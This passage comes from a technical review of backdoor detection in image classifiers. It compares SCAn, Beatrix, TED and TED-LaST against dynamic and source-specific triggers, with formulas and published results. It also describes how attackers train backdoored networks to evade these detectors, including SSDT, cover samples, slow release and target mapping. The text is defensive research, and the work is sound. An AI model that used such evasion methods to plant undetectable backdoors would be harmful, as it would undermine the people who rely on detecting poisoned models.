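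Equal means cannot fully explain these results. On GTSRB, SCAn flagged triggered images more than twice as often as clean ones, so some difference between the groups must have remained. Equal means would not explain the false alarms either. If the clean images were spread evenly over the classes, only about 47 of them belonged to the target class, so at least 700 of the false alarms came from classes without triggered images. This suggests that SCAn's model of normal variation no longer fitted the clean classes, as Ma and colleagues argue. Ma and colleagues do not explain why the two datasets differ.

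A shortage of clean data may have contributed on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues set aside 30 clean images per class for the defender, which is 1,290 on GTSRB but 300 on CIFAR-10. If SCAn used the same images, its covariance estimate was much poorer on CIFAR-10. But the shortage can't be the whole cause, because SCAn scored 93.5% on CIFAR-10 against universal triggers.

### Older detectors on the same attack

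Ma and colleagues also tested the older detectors and MNTD, which trains a classifier to recognise backdoored networks from their outputs. The table gives F1 scores. STRIP and SentiNet check images, Neural Cleanse and Activation Clustering check classes, and ABS and MNTD check whole networks, so the scores are more useful for seeing how much each detector declines than for ranking the detectors.

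| Detector | GTSRB, universal | GTSRB, dynamic | CIFAR-10, universal | CIFAR-10, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 91.9% | 29.7% | 91.7% | 28.3% |
| SentiNet | 93.8% | 0% | 93.5% | 0% |
| Neural Cleanse | 75.4% | 12.4% | 66.7% | 30.8% |
| Activation Clustering | 92.5% | 11.1% | 79.1% | 42.1% |
| ABS | 87.7% | 32.7% | 63.2% | 42.3% |
| MNTD | 85.8% | 69.4% | 77.3% | 60.4% |

SentiNet caught none of the triggered images, because the dynamic triggers were spread over separate parts of the image and did not work on the other images SentiNet pasted them onto. STRIP's blending also disrupts the match between a trigger and its image, and Neural Cleanse has no single pattern to find.

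Activation Clustering still flagged 74.4% of the target classes on GTSRB, but it also flagged about 500 of the 1,806 clean ones. MNTD performed best. On GTSRB, it recognised 55.8% of the backdoored networks, and 91.8% of the networks it flagged were backdoored.

All these results come from Ma and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method. They wrote their own versions of SCAn, SentiNet and Activation Clustering and used existing code for the others. Their versions did well on universal triggers, so the code was not simply faulty, but the settings may not have suited dynamic triggers. STRIP's scores on GTSRB imply that it flagged about 32% of clean images, far above the roughly 1% its designers aimed for, so Ma and colleagues probably set the threshold differently.

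*PiDAn* (2022), which proposes another rival method, also reports poor results for SCAn. In its tests, SCAn identified about 60% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 40% of authentic ones. SCAn found infected classes about as often as PiDAn did, but with many more false alarms.

### When the attacker can only supply data

Qi and colleagues tested SCAn in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* and got very different results. They also developed a competing detector, but their attacker could only poison the training data. They poisoned 0.3% of each dataset with input-aware triggers, or about 150 images on CIFAR-10 and 118 on GTSRB. SCAn found 96.0% of these images on CIFAR-10 with no false positives, and 78.5% on GTSRB with a false positive rate of 1.0%. Removing the flagged images and retraining reduced the attack success rate to about 10% on both datasets.

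The older run-time detectors also worked when adapted to search training data. STRIP found 99.8% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 96.9% on GTSRB, with false positive rates of 10% and 11%. SentiNet found 100% and 79.7%, respectively, at a false positive rate of 5%.

The difference probably comes from how the networks learned the trigger. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, a tenth of the training images carried a pattern made for another image and kept their correct labels. Qi and colleagues list correctly labelled triggered images for several other attacks but not for this one. Without such images, training would not have taught their networks that a pattern should work only on its own image, so the networks could treat all the patterns as one trigger. The backdoor may therefore have behaved much like a universal one, even though the patterns varied.

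The attacker's access does not explain every disagreement. Li and colleagues' steganographic attack needs only poisoned data. In Qi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, SCAn found 92.4% of the attack's poisoned images. When Ma and colleagues tested the same attack on ImageNet, SCAn identified only eight of 20 target classes offline. At run time it detected 45.8% of triggered images, with a false positive rate of about 12%. The datasets, networks and numbers of poisoned images all differed, so these tests cannot show which difference mattered.

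Qi and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, SCAn detected nearly all the poisoned images with dynamic triggers but none of TaCT's, the reverse of the expected order of difficulty.

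## Detecting dynamic triggers from correlations between features

Beatrix (Ma et al., NDSS 2023) can detect triggered images even when their average representation matches that of genuine images. It measures which features are active together in an image and compares the pattern with that of clean images of the predicted class. The defender needs access to the network's internal activations and some clean images of every class. Beatrix scores each image separately, so it can flag the first triggered image to arrive, whereas SCAn needs about 50.

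The method comes from research on recognising images that belong to none of a network's classes, such as a house number shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles (Sastry and Oore, 2019, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*). The network still has to label such an image. If it predicts "dog" but its internal activations are unlike those for other dogs, the label is suspect. Ma and colleagues apply the same reasoning to triggered images, because a cat with a trigger may be labelled "dog" even though the image still shows a cat.

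### The Gram matrix

Most image classifiers contain convolutional layers, which apply a set of small filters at every position in the image. Each filter produces one channel of the layer's output, a grid of activations also known as a feature map. For a layer with $n$ channels and $m$ positions, the activations form a matrix $v$ with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. The Gram matrix multiplies every pair of channels together, position by position, and adds up the products:

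$$G = vv^T \qquad\qquad G_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} v_{ik}v_{jk}$$

An off-diagonal entry is large when two channels are strongly active at the same positions. Each diagonal entry measures the overall strength of a single channel.

Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions, and two images $A$ and $B$ produce these activations:

$$v_A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad v_B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

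Each channel has an average activation of 1 in both images, so averages cannot distinguish them. The Gram matrices can:

$$G_A = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 8 \\ 8 & 8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad G_B = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two channels respond at the same places in $A$ and at different places in $B$.

### Why groups with equal means can still differ

The Gram matrix also helps when a detector compares groups of images. Write the activations at one position as $x = \mu + e$, where $\mu$ is the group's mean and $e$ averages to zero. Multiplying out gives

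$$xx^T = \mu\mu^T + \mu e^T + e\mu^T + ee^T$$

Over many images, the two middle terms average to zero and the last one averages to the covariance matrix $S$. The expected Gram matrix at that position is therefore

$$E(xx^T) = \mu\mu^T + S$$

and the matrix for the whole layer adds up these terms over all positions. If genuine images have mean $\mu_1$ and covariance $S_1$, and triggered images have $\mu_2$ and $S_2$, the expected matrices differ by

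$$\mu_1\mu_1^T - \mu_2\mu_2^T + S_1 - S_2$$

When the means are equal, the first two terms cancel but $S_1 - S_2$ remains. In the earlier example, the activation had mean 0 in both groups, so its average square equals its variance, which is 1 for genuine images and 4 for triggered ones.

In a Gram matrix, a difference in means can also cancel a difference in covariance. Risser, Wilmot and Barnes (2017), in *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses*, give the example of one channel that is 0.707 everywhere and another that is 0 at half the positions and 1 at the rest. The means are 0.707 and 0.5, and the variances are 0 and 0.25, but the average squared activation is 0.5 for both, so their Gram matrices are identical.

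Higher-order Gram matrices can distinguish such cases. The matrix of order $p$ raises every activation to the power $p$ before multiplying, then takes the $p$-th root of each entry:

$$G^p = \left(v^p (v^p)^T\right)^{1/p}$$

Raising activations to a power gives the strongest ones more weight. With four positions, the two channels in the example both have a first-order entry of 2, but their second-order entries are 1 and 1.41.

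Beatrix combines the entries for all orders from 1 to a limit $P$. Each matrix is symmetric, so Beatrix needs only the entries on and above the diagonal. For a layer with 512 channels, four orders give 525,312 such entries. Sastry and Oore used orders up to 10. Ma and colleagues began with 9 but found that the false positive rate was stable from $P = 4$ upwards, while the time per image rose from 8.9 microseconds with one order to 78.5 with nine. They used four orders in most of their experiments.

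### Scoring one image

Beatrix learns a normal range for each entry in each class. From the clean images of the class, it computes the entry's median and its median absolute deviation (MAD), and sets the range as

$$\text{min} = \text{median} - 10 \times \text{MAD} \qquad\qquad \text{max} = \text{median} + 10 \times \text{MAD}$$

When a new image arrives, Beatrix uses the ranges for the class that the network predicts. An entry $s$ inside its range gets a deviation of 0, and an entry outside gets a deviation relative to the limit it has crossed:

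$$\delta(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if min} \le s \le \text{max} \\ (\text{min} - s)/\text{min} & \text{if } s < \text{min} \\ (s - \text{max})/\text{max} & \text{if } s > \text{max} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an entry has a median of 40 among clean dogs and a median absolute deviation of 2. The range is 20 to 60. An entry of 50 gets a deviation of 0, and an entry of 75 gets 15/60, or 0.25. The image's score is the average deviation over all entries.

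A single entry is weak evidence. For the activation with variance 1 in genuine images and 4 in triggered ones, the squared activation has an upper limit of about 4.6, which about 3% of genuine images and 28% of triggered ones exceed. With 100 such entries, all independent, a typical genuine image would have about three outside their ranges and a typical triggered one about 28. Real entries are not independent, so 100 of them provide less evidence than this, but there are hundreds of thousands.

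The ranges are less sensitive to low values than to high ones. If a layer's activations are never negative, its Gram entries can't be negative either. The lower limit then has an effect only if the median absolute deviation is less than a tenth of the median. For entries that vary more than this, Beatrix can only detect values that are too high.

To set the threshold, the defender repeatedly holds out some of the clean images, computes the ranges from the rest and scores the ones held out. Using the 95th percentile of these scores as the threshold gives a false positive rate of about 5%.

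Ma and colleagues treat each entry separately, since the entries already describe how pairs of channels vary together. They decided against fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the entries because its covariance matrix would be enormous and the defender has few clean images.

### Finding the infected class

Beatrix can also look for infected classes offline. It divides the images that the network assigns to each class into flagged and unflagged groups, then measures how much the two groups differ.

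The measure is based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions. It uses a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how similar two points are. If $x$ and $x'$ come from distribution $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ from distribution $Q$, then

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = E\,k(x,x') + E\,k(y,y') - 2E\,k(x,y)$$

The result is large when points resemble others from their own group more than those from the other group. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y) = \exp(-\beta\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$, it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Here $\beta$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

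Suppose every value in $P$ is 0, while half the values in $Q$ are −1 and half are 1. Both means are 0. With $\beta = 1$, the average similarity is 1 within $P$, 0.51 within $Q$ and 0.37 between them, so the squared discrepancy is $1 + 0.51 - 0.74$, or about 0.77. The linear kernel $k(x,y) = xy$ compares only the means and gives 0.

Gram matrices are closely related to this measure. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) proved in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* that matching the Gram matrices of two images is equivalent to minimising the discrepancy between their features, measured with a second-order polynomial kernel. That kernel is sensitive to differences in means and covariances, while the Gaussian kernel also picks up finer differences in the shape of the feature distributions.

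Ma and colleagues use a regularised version, which Danafar, Rancoita and colleagues (2013), in *Testing Hypotheses by Regularized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, developed to work better on small samples. It subtracts a multiple of the average similarity within each group:

$$\text{RMMD}(P,Q) = \text{MMD}^2(P,Q) - \lambda_P\,E\,k(x,x') - \lambda_Q\,E\,k(y,y')$$

Danafar and colleagues found that the test detects differences best when both multipliers are 1. The terms within each group then cancel, leaving only $-2E\,k(x,y)$, so the value depends entirely on how similar the two groups are to each other.

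The two groups differ even in a clean class, because the flagged images are its least typical members. Beatrix therefore compares the classes with one another as SCAn does, using the same threshold of $e^2$.

This comparison still requires most classes to be clean, so it fails against an all-to-all attack. Most classes in networks with an all-to-all backdoor had much larger RMMD values than the clean classes of a network with a single target. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that Beatrix can still detect the attack, but to use this difference, a defender would need to know what values to expect from a clean network.

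### Results on dynamic triggers

Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix against the same input-aware attack used to test SCAn. The false positive rates below are again calculated from the published precision and the size of each test.

| Test | F1, universal | F1, dynamic | True positive rate, dynamic | False positive rate, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, offline | 96.8% | 91.1% | 95.3% | 0.3% |
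| CIFAR-10, offline | 92.7% | 90.9% | 100% | 2.2% |
| GTSRB, run time | 98.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, run time | 97.2% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 4.8% |

Beatrix did about as well on dynamic triggers as on universal ones. SCAn's F1 scores on the same dynamic triggers ranged from 33.0% to 75.3%.

Offline, Beatrix found 41 of the 43 target classes on GTSRB and wrongly flagged six of 1,806 clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it found all ten target classes and wrongly flagged two of 90 clean ones. As with SCAn, false alarms were far more common than the one-in-a-billion rate claimed for the threshold.

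Beatrix also identified the infected class in networks trained on VGGFace and on 100 ImageNet classes, where the images are 224 by 224 pixels.

Beatrix also detected Li and colleagues' steganographic attack. On ImageNet, it found 17 of 20 target classes without a false alarm, compared with eight for SCAn. At run time, it detected 98.5% of triggered images, with a false positive rate of about 1%.

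Beatrix performed worse against WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. It identified the infected class on CIFAR-10 but detected only 89.9% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 5%. WaNet applies the same distortion to every image, but which pixels change depends on the image's content.

Beatrix had a detection rate of 92.1% at the same false positive rate against Lin and colleagues' composite attack, whose trigger was a combination of an airplane and an automobile. Its detection rate was 98.5% against simulated reflections on GTSRB, even at a false positive rate of 1%. It also detected at least 99.8% of triggered images in two backdoored pretrained image encoders, again at a 1% false positive rate.

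### Restoring the Gaussian assumptions

Ma and colleagues also tested two variants of Beatrix. One sets the ranges using the mean and variance of each entry instead of the median and median absolute deviation. The other replaces RMMD with a Mahalanobis distance, which assumes the groups are normally distributed. The second change affects only the search for infected classes. The table gives F1 scores on dynamic triggers.

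| Version | GTSRB, offline | CIFAR-10, offline | GTSRB, run time | CIFAR-10, run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Beatrix | 91.1% | 90.9% | 99.8% | 97.2% |
| Mean and variance | 86.6% | 62.5% | 96.6% | 86.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 75.0% | 15.4% | not applicable | not applicable |

The Mahalanobis version found only one of the ten target classes on CIFAR-10, and the version with means and variances found five. Each of the ten networks accounts for ten percentage points of the true positive rate, so these rates are coarse, but the two versions rank in the same order on GTSRB.

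At run time, using means and variances mainly produced more false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the true positive rate fell only from 99.0% to 95.0%, while the false positive rate rose from 4.8% to about 25%. This version still did much better than SCAn, which scored 33.0% on the same test, so the robust ranges cannot account for most of Beatrix's advantage. The Gram matrices probably account for a large part of it, and the separate ranges for each class may too.

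Neither altered version removes the Gram matrices or keeps only their diagonals. The tests therefore don't show how much of the success comes from correlations between channels and how much from the strength of individual channels.

### How much clean data Beatrix needs

Ma and colleagues gave Beatrix 30 clean images per class by default, which was never more than 6% of a dataset. In one test, eight were enough to identify the infected class. That test does not show whether eight would be enough to classify individual images, which also depends on an accurate threshold.

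Beatrix still identified the infected class when up to five of the 30 images, about 16%, carried triggers. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, it was much more robust to such contamination than Sastry and Oore's detector, which sets the range for each entry from the lowest and highest values in the training data. A single triggered image can therefore extend a range to include its own value. Beatrix uses the median, which shifts only to about the 60th percentile of the other 25 values if five of the 30 are extremely high.

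Beatrix also worked when they randomly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of all 30 clean images, which makes a class more varied.

### Conflicting results from other researchers

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports very different results for the input-aware attack. The task was to find triggered images in a training set, using ten clean images per class. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix detected 0.4% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, it detected 65.0% and wrongly flagged 10.3%. SCAn detected more than 99% of the triggered images on both datasets and wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of the clean ones.

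Beatrix did no better overall on two other attacks. On CIFAR-10, it detected 0.9% of triggered images for WaNet and 10.3% for the steganographic attack. On Tiny ImageNet, it detected 75.9% and 0.5%, respectively. Dynamic triggers cannot be the only reason for the low detection rates, since Beatrix also detected 1.1% of images with the simple patch from *BadNets* on Tiny ImageNet.

The conditions favoured SCAn because the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, that puts about 5,000 triggered images in a class with 5,000 genuine ones, and SCAn's statistic works best when the two groups are equal in size. When the attacker poisoned only 0.5% of the data, SCAn detected almost none of the triggered images.

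Beatrix's poor performance is harder to explain. Both groups of researchers used an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and ten clean images per class is more than the eight that were enough in Ma and colleagues' test. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix flagged input-aware images far less often than clean ones, so by its measure they looked more typical. This could happen if the triggers weakened the activations, because Beatrix is less sensitive to low values. Differences in the code, the choice of layer or the training could also be responsible.

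The same experiments covered TaCT, the source-specific attack, which Ma and colleagues did not test. Beatrix detected 75.9% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 20.0%, and 45.5% on Tiny ImageNet, with a rate of 10.1%. SCAn detected all of them with no false positives. *BARBIE* (2025), which presents a newer detector, nevertheless lists Beatrix as effective against both source-specific and sample-specific triggers, though not against adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues had themselves trained a network to evade Beatrix, and the detection rate fell sharply at the strongest usable setting.

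Beatrix also needs one predicted class per image. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted it to segmentation networks, which label every pixel, by grouping images by the class covering the largest area. The adapted version was ineffective, perhaps partly because images in the same group can differ greatly in their other content.

### The assumption that remains

Beatrix relies on triggered images looking unusual in a fixed feature space, the Gram entries of a chosen layer. It does not require representations to be normally distributed or triggered images to have a different mean. If a triggered image's entries fall within the ranges for the target class, it gets the same score as a genuine image.

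A detector that examines a single layer could miss the stage at which clean and triggered inputs differ. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced clean and triggered CIFAR-10 images through four layers of an 18-layer ResNet. In a two-dimensional view, the two groups were indistinguishable at first, moved apart in the middle layers and came back together at the end.

Mo and colleagues object more broadly that earlier detectors all depend on a space in which distances separate normal inputs from malicious ones. They designed SSDT, an attack whose triggers are both source-specific and dynamic, to show that this separation can fail. Their detector instead tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

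## Triggers that are both source-specific and dynamic

Mo and colleagues designed the SSDT (source-specific and dynamic-triggers) attack as a worst case. In a face-recognition system, it would let only the administrator pass as the CEO, and only with a pattern generated for the specific photograph used. The attacker controls the whole training process and knows the existing detectors. The defender receives the finished network, can read the output of every layer and has a small set of clean images.

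### Four conditions and four accuracies

SSDT has to meet four conditions, which combine those for source-specific and sample-specific triggers. Clean images keep their correct label. With its own trigger, an image from a source class gets the target label, while an image from any other class keeps its correct label. A trigger made for a different image must fail, even if both images come from the source class. For example, a pattern made for one photograph of the administrator must not work on another.

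The attack trains the classifier and the generator together on examples of all four cases. Triggered images from non-source classes serve the same purpose as TaCT's cover samples, and images carrying another image's trigger serve the same purpose as the mismatched patterns in the input-aware attack.

Mo and colleagues check each condition with its own accuracy, using one source class for each target:

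| Test images | Correct or intended answer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | True class | 98.98% | 93.68% | 98.86% |
| Source class, own trigger | Target label | 99.47% | 98.40% | 99.31% |
| Other classes, own trigger | True class | 97.18% | 93.39% | 97.57% |
| Another image's trigger | True class | 97.03% | 89.63% | 94.98% |

Networks trained without a backdoor scored 99.37%, 94.50% and 99.10% on clean images, so the attack costs less than one percentage point of accuracy.

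The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. On CIFAR-10, another image's trigger lowers accuracy by about four points. But if the test images came evenly from all ten classes, only a tenth of them belonged to the source class, where a borrowed trigger is most likely to work. If all the extra errors were in that class, borrowed triggers would succeed on about 40% of its images. A separate figure for the source class would show how reusable the triggers are.

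### How earlier detectors scored

Mo and colleagues gave each detector 1,000 clean images and set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate. They then tested it on 2,000 source-class images with working triggers, 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images from other classes whose triggers had no effect. The table gives the share of working triggers detected and, after the slash, the share of ineffective triggers flagged.

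| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.5% / 4.0% | 0% / 7.0% | 0.5% / 4.0% |
| SentiNet | 2.75% / 4.5% | 6.75% / 5.0% | 5.25% / 5.0% |
| SCAn | 44.0% / 5.0% | 36.5% / 5.0% | 99.5% / 5.0% |
| Beatrix | 82.5% / 4.3% | 90.0% / 46.7% | 100% / 62.6% |

All four flagged between 4% and 6% of the clean images. SentiNet therefore did about as well as flagging images at random, and STRIP did worse, because blending made triggered images less predictable than clean ones. Giving STRIP the source class, which had helped a little against TaCT, did not make it effective here, because blending still breaks the match between a pattern and its image.

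SCAn missed more than half the attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but almost none on GTSRB. Mo and colleagues' conclusion that SSDT defeats all existing detectors is therefore too strong.

The claim is too strong for Beatrix as well. Beatrix caught most of the working triggers, and its overall accuracy is low mainly because it also flagged ineffective ones. Whether those count as false alarms depends on the attack. If the trigger is a fixed object such as a pair of sunglasses, innocent people will wear it, and flagging them is a false alarm. An SSDT pattern comes from a generator that only the attacker has, so an image carrying one is suspicious whatever its class. Excluding ineffective triggers, Beatrix detected every attack on GTSRB while flagging 4.1% of clean images. Its main weakness in these tests was that it missed 10% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 17.5% on MNIST.

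Le and colleagues tested two newer detectors on SSDT. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and IBD-PSC amplifies activations inside the network, and both then check whether the prediction stays the same. The test measured AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen triggered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

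### TED: following an input through the layers

When a trigger makes the network label an image of a cat "dog", the image still has a cat's shapes and textures. Its activations should therefore resemble those of other cat images in the early layers and move towards those of dog images only later. The activations of a real dog image should stay near those of other dog images throughout the network. Mo and colleagues built their detector, TED (topological evolution dynamics), on this difference.

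The defender stores $m$ clean images from each of the $C$ classes. When a new image $x$ arrives and the network predicts class $\hat y$, TED takes these steps:

1. At each layer $l$, sort all $C \times m$ stored images by the Euclidean distance between their activations and those of $x$.
2. Find the nearest stored image that belongs to class $\hat y$ and record its place in the list.
3. Collect the places into a vector with one entry per layer.

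If $v_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored image at layer $l$, the entry for that layer is

$$K_l(x) = \min\{k : c(v_{(k)}) = \hat y\}$$

and the whole feature is $[K_1(x), K_2(x), \dots, K_N(x)]$. A rank of 1 means that the closest stored image belongs to the predicted class. Mo and colleagues use ranks because layers differ in size, which makes a distance of 5 in one layer incomparable with a distance of 5 in another.

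An outlier test then compares the vector with those of the stored images, which come from ranking each stored image against the others. The test uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The anomaly score adds up the new vector's distances to these directions, giving more weight to directions with little normal variation. The threshold is set so that a share $\alpha$ of the stored images, normally 5%, scores above it.

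Here is an invented example with five layers and 200 stored images, 20 from each of ten classes:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average clean image | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean dog | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Triggered cat, labelled "dog" | 13 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 1 |

At layer 3, thirteen stored images are closer to the triggered cat than the nearest dog is. By layer 5, the nearest image is a dog, so a detector that used only that layer would not flag the input.

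Suppose clean images vary almost entirely along the direction (4, 3, 0, 0, 0), because an image with a high rank in the first layer tends to have one in the second. The clean dog differs from the average by (4, 3, 0, 0, 0), which is normal variation, and the triggered cat differs by (8, 6, 12, 5, 0). A simplified score is the length of what remains after removing the part along the normal direction. Nothing remains for the dog, so its score is 0. Subtracting twice the normal direction from the cat's difference leaves (0, 0, 12, 5, 0), so its score is $\sqrt{144 + 25} = 13$. The cat's score comes entirely from layers 3 and 4, where clean images already lie among others of their own class.

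### Detection rates, layers and clean data

TED detected all the working SSDT triggers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. It flagged between 4.6% and 5.5% of clean images and at most 4.0% of ineffective triggers. When Mo and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from 5% to as little as 1%, the true positive rate stayed above 92.5% on all three datasets.

On attacks that were either source-specific or dynamic, but not both, TED did about as well as the detectors designed for them. It caught 91.6% of input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on GTSRB. Beatrix caught 99.0% and 99.8% but raised more false alarms. Against TaCT, TED reached a true positive rate of 95% with false positive rates of 0.75% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on GTSRB, close to SCAn's published rates. Like Beatrix, TED can flag the first triggered image to arrive. It also detected 94.7% of images with Lin and colleagues' composite trigger, at a false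 positive rate of 5%.

TED needed more clean data for larger images. With 200 stored images per class, its AUROC on SSDT was 0.997 for 100 ImageNet classes and 0.930 for PubFig, a dataset of 83 people's faces.

TED does not need every layer. Its accuracy mostly stayed above 90% when it used random subsets of an 18-layer network's convolutional layers. The choice of layers matters more in small networks. Against the composite attack on a four-layer network, TED's AUROC was 0.742 with convolutional layers alone and 0.985 with the other layers added. TED also detected 99.5% of TaCT triggers on MNIST in a two-layer network, where it can hardly track how an input changes across layers. Part of its success may therefore come from a single layer where clean and triggered inputs differ.

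The main SSDT tests used 20 clean images per class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 in total on GTSRB. Le and colleagues reran TED with fewer, again measuring AUROC:

| Clean images per class | SSDT, CIFAR-10 | SSDT, GTSRB | TaCT, CIFAR-10 | TaCT, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 0.7428 | 0.9328 |
| 10 | 0.9716 | 0.9996 | 0.7516 | 0.8916 |
| 5 | 0.9248 | 0.9996 | 0.6860 | 0.8440 |
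| 2 | 0.7536 | 0.9388 | 0.8904 | 0.5436 |

These results confirm that TED detects SSDT when it has 20 images per class. But TED did far worse on TaCT than Mo and colleagues reported, even though TaCT's trigger is a fixed pattern. This may be because Mo and colleagues used the smaller networks from the original TaCT experiments, while Le and colleagues used an 18-layer ResNet. SSDT was designed to defeat detectors that compare representations, so it is not necessarily the hardest attack for TED, which compares ranks. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes and five clean images for each, TED's AUROC on SSDT fell to 0.756.

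### Attackers who know about TED

An attacker cannot train a network directly to produce normal ranks, because a rank changes in jumps and gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. Mo and colleagues tried three substitutes. Each adds a term to the training loss that rewards triggered images for one of the following:

- being closer to an image of the target class than to any image of another class;
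- being close to the target class's average representation;
- matching images of the target class in the first few layers.

In all three tests on MNIST, the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time and TED still detected every triggered image, with an AUROC of 0.99.

If the first substitute's loss term were zero at every layer, the nearest neighbour of each triggered image would always belong to the target class, so the ranks would all be 1 and TED would have nothing to detect. Mo and colleagues report that the total loss fell, but they don't specify a layer in their formula or give a final value for this term. They also tried only one weight for it. Their attempt failed on an easy dataset, but a better-tuned one might succeed.

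Mo and colleagues also tested an attack that relabelled some of the source class's clean images as the target class, so that triggered images would have clean neighbours with the target label. TED detected every triggered image until the share of relabelled images passed 20%. At 50%, it detected only half of the triggered images, but the network's accuracy on the target class had also dropped to about 50%.

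They argue that a defender could easily spot so many wrong labels in the training data. This is true only if the defender has the data. In SSDT's own setting, the attacker trains the network and hands over only the result, so the loss of accuracy would reveal the attack instead.

### TED-LaST: three poisoning strategies

Later attacks weakened TED by changing only the training data. In *TED-LaST*, Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) group the methods under three names. "Laundry" means adding cover samples. "Slow release" means training the network on only parts of the trigger and using the complete trigger afterwards. "Target mapping" means giving one trigger several target labels, depending on the source class and sometimes the trigger's strength.

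They trace TED's difficulties to two features of its design. TED fits one outlier test to the ranks of all classes together, so a triggered image can pass if its path would be normal for any class, even an unrelated one. TED also treats all layers alike, so a small difference in one layer that would reveal the trigger can be lost in the natural variation of the others.

To show that a difference remains, they add up the changes in rank from layer to layer:

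$$\text{CTD}(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N-1} |K_{l+1}(x) - K_l(x)|$$

In the invented example, this cumulative topological distance is 8 for the clean dog and 20 for the triggered cat. In the experiments, triggered images tended to have larger distances than clean images of the target class, though the two distributions overlapped.

TED-LaST makes two changes. It fits a separate outlier test for each class, and it multiplies each rank by a weight that depends on how well the layer separates that class from the rest. To find the weight, it links each stored image to its nearest neighbours in the layer and computes the modularity of the resulting graph, which measures how far links stay within groups. For a graph with $M$ links,

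$$Q = \sum_{i} \left[\frac{E_i}{M} - \left(\frac{k_i}{2M}\right)^2\right]$$

where $E_i$ is the number of links inside group $i$ and $k_i$ is the number of link ends that belong to it. The two groups are the class in question and everything else.

If there are 100 links, 20 of the link ends belong to dogs and 180 to other classes. When 8 links join two dogs and 88 join two other images, $Q$ is 0.96 minus the 0.82 expected from random linking, or 0.14. When only one link joins two dogs and 81 join two other images, $Q$ is 0. TED-LaST rescales the layers' $Q$ values so that the best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst gets 0, which removes the worst layer.

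The table compares the true positive rates of the two versions, calculated from the published precision and F1 scores. The Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks combine laundry with slow release.

| Attack | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend, CIFAR-10 | 57% | 93% |
| Adap-Patch, CIFAR-10 | 70% | 91% |
| Adap-Blend, GTSRB | 96% | 97% |
| Adap-Patch, GTSRB | 45% | 100% |
| Slow release and target mapping by class and strength, CIFAR-10 | 44% | 80% |
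| All three strategies, CIFAR-10 | 67% | 85% |
| All three strategies, GTSRB | 96% | 100% |

On GTSRB, Adap-Patch was the only attack that seriously weakened TED's detection. TED's F1 score never fell below 95% against the twelve other combinations of strategies that Mo, Cheng and colleagues tried, leaving little room for improvement. Adding more strategies did not always make an attack harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, for example, adding laundry to slow release and target mapping raised TED's true positive rate from 44% to 67%.

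Combining all three strategies also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 78.8% and the attack success rate to 84.1%, compared with 86.4% and 99.8% for a plain backdoor.

On 100 ImageNet classes, TED-LaST's F1 scores ranged from 87.1% to 98.1%, but the experiment did not include the original TED. On SSDT, TED-LaST had an AUROC of 1.

These results used 200 clean images per class, ten times as many as TED's first tests on CIFAR-10. The number of images matters more when each class is tested separately, because each test can use only its own class's images. Mixing in images from even one other class lowered the AUROC, which supports separating the classes. None of the experiments involved an attacker who trained a network specifically to evade TED-LaST.

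### Whether ranks remove the separability assumption

TED assumes that triggered images are separable from clean ones in their paths across many layers, rather than in their representations in one layer. Mo and colleagues present it as a way to avoid searching for a space in which distances separate the two, but it still relies on distances. It computes ranks from Euclidean distances in each layer, and these ranks stay the same if every distance in the layer doubles, which lets TED combine layers of different sizes. Its outlier test then measures distances between rank vectors, and it works only if the vectors of triggered images lie apart from those of clean ones.

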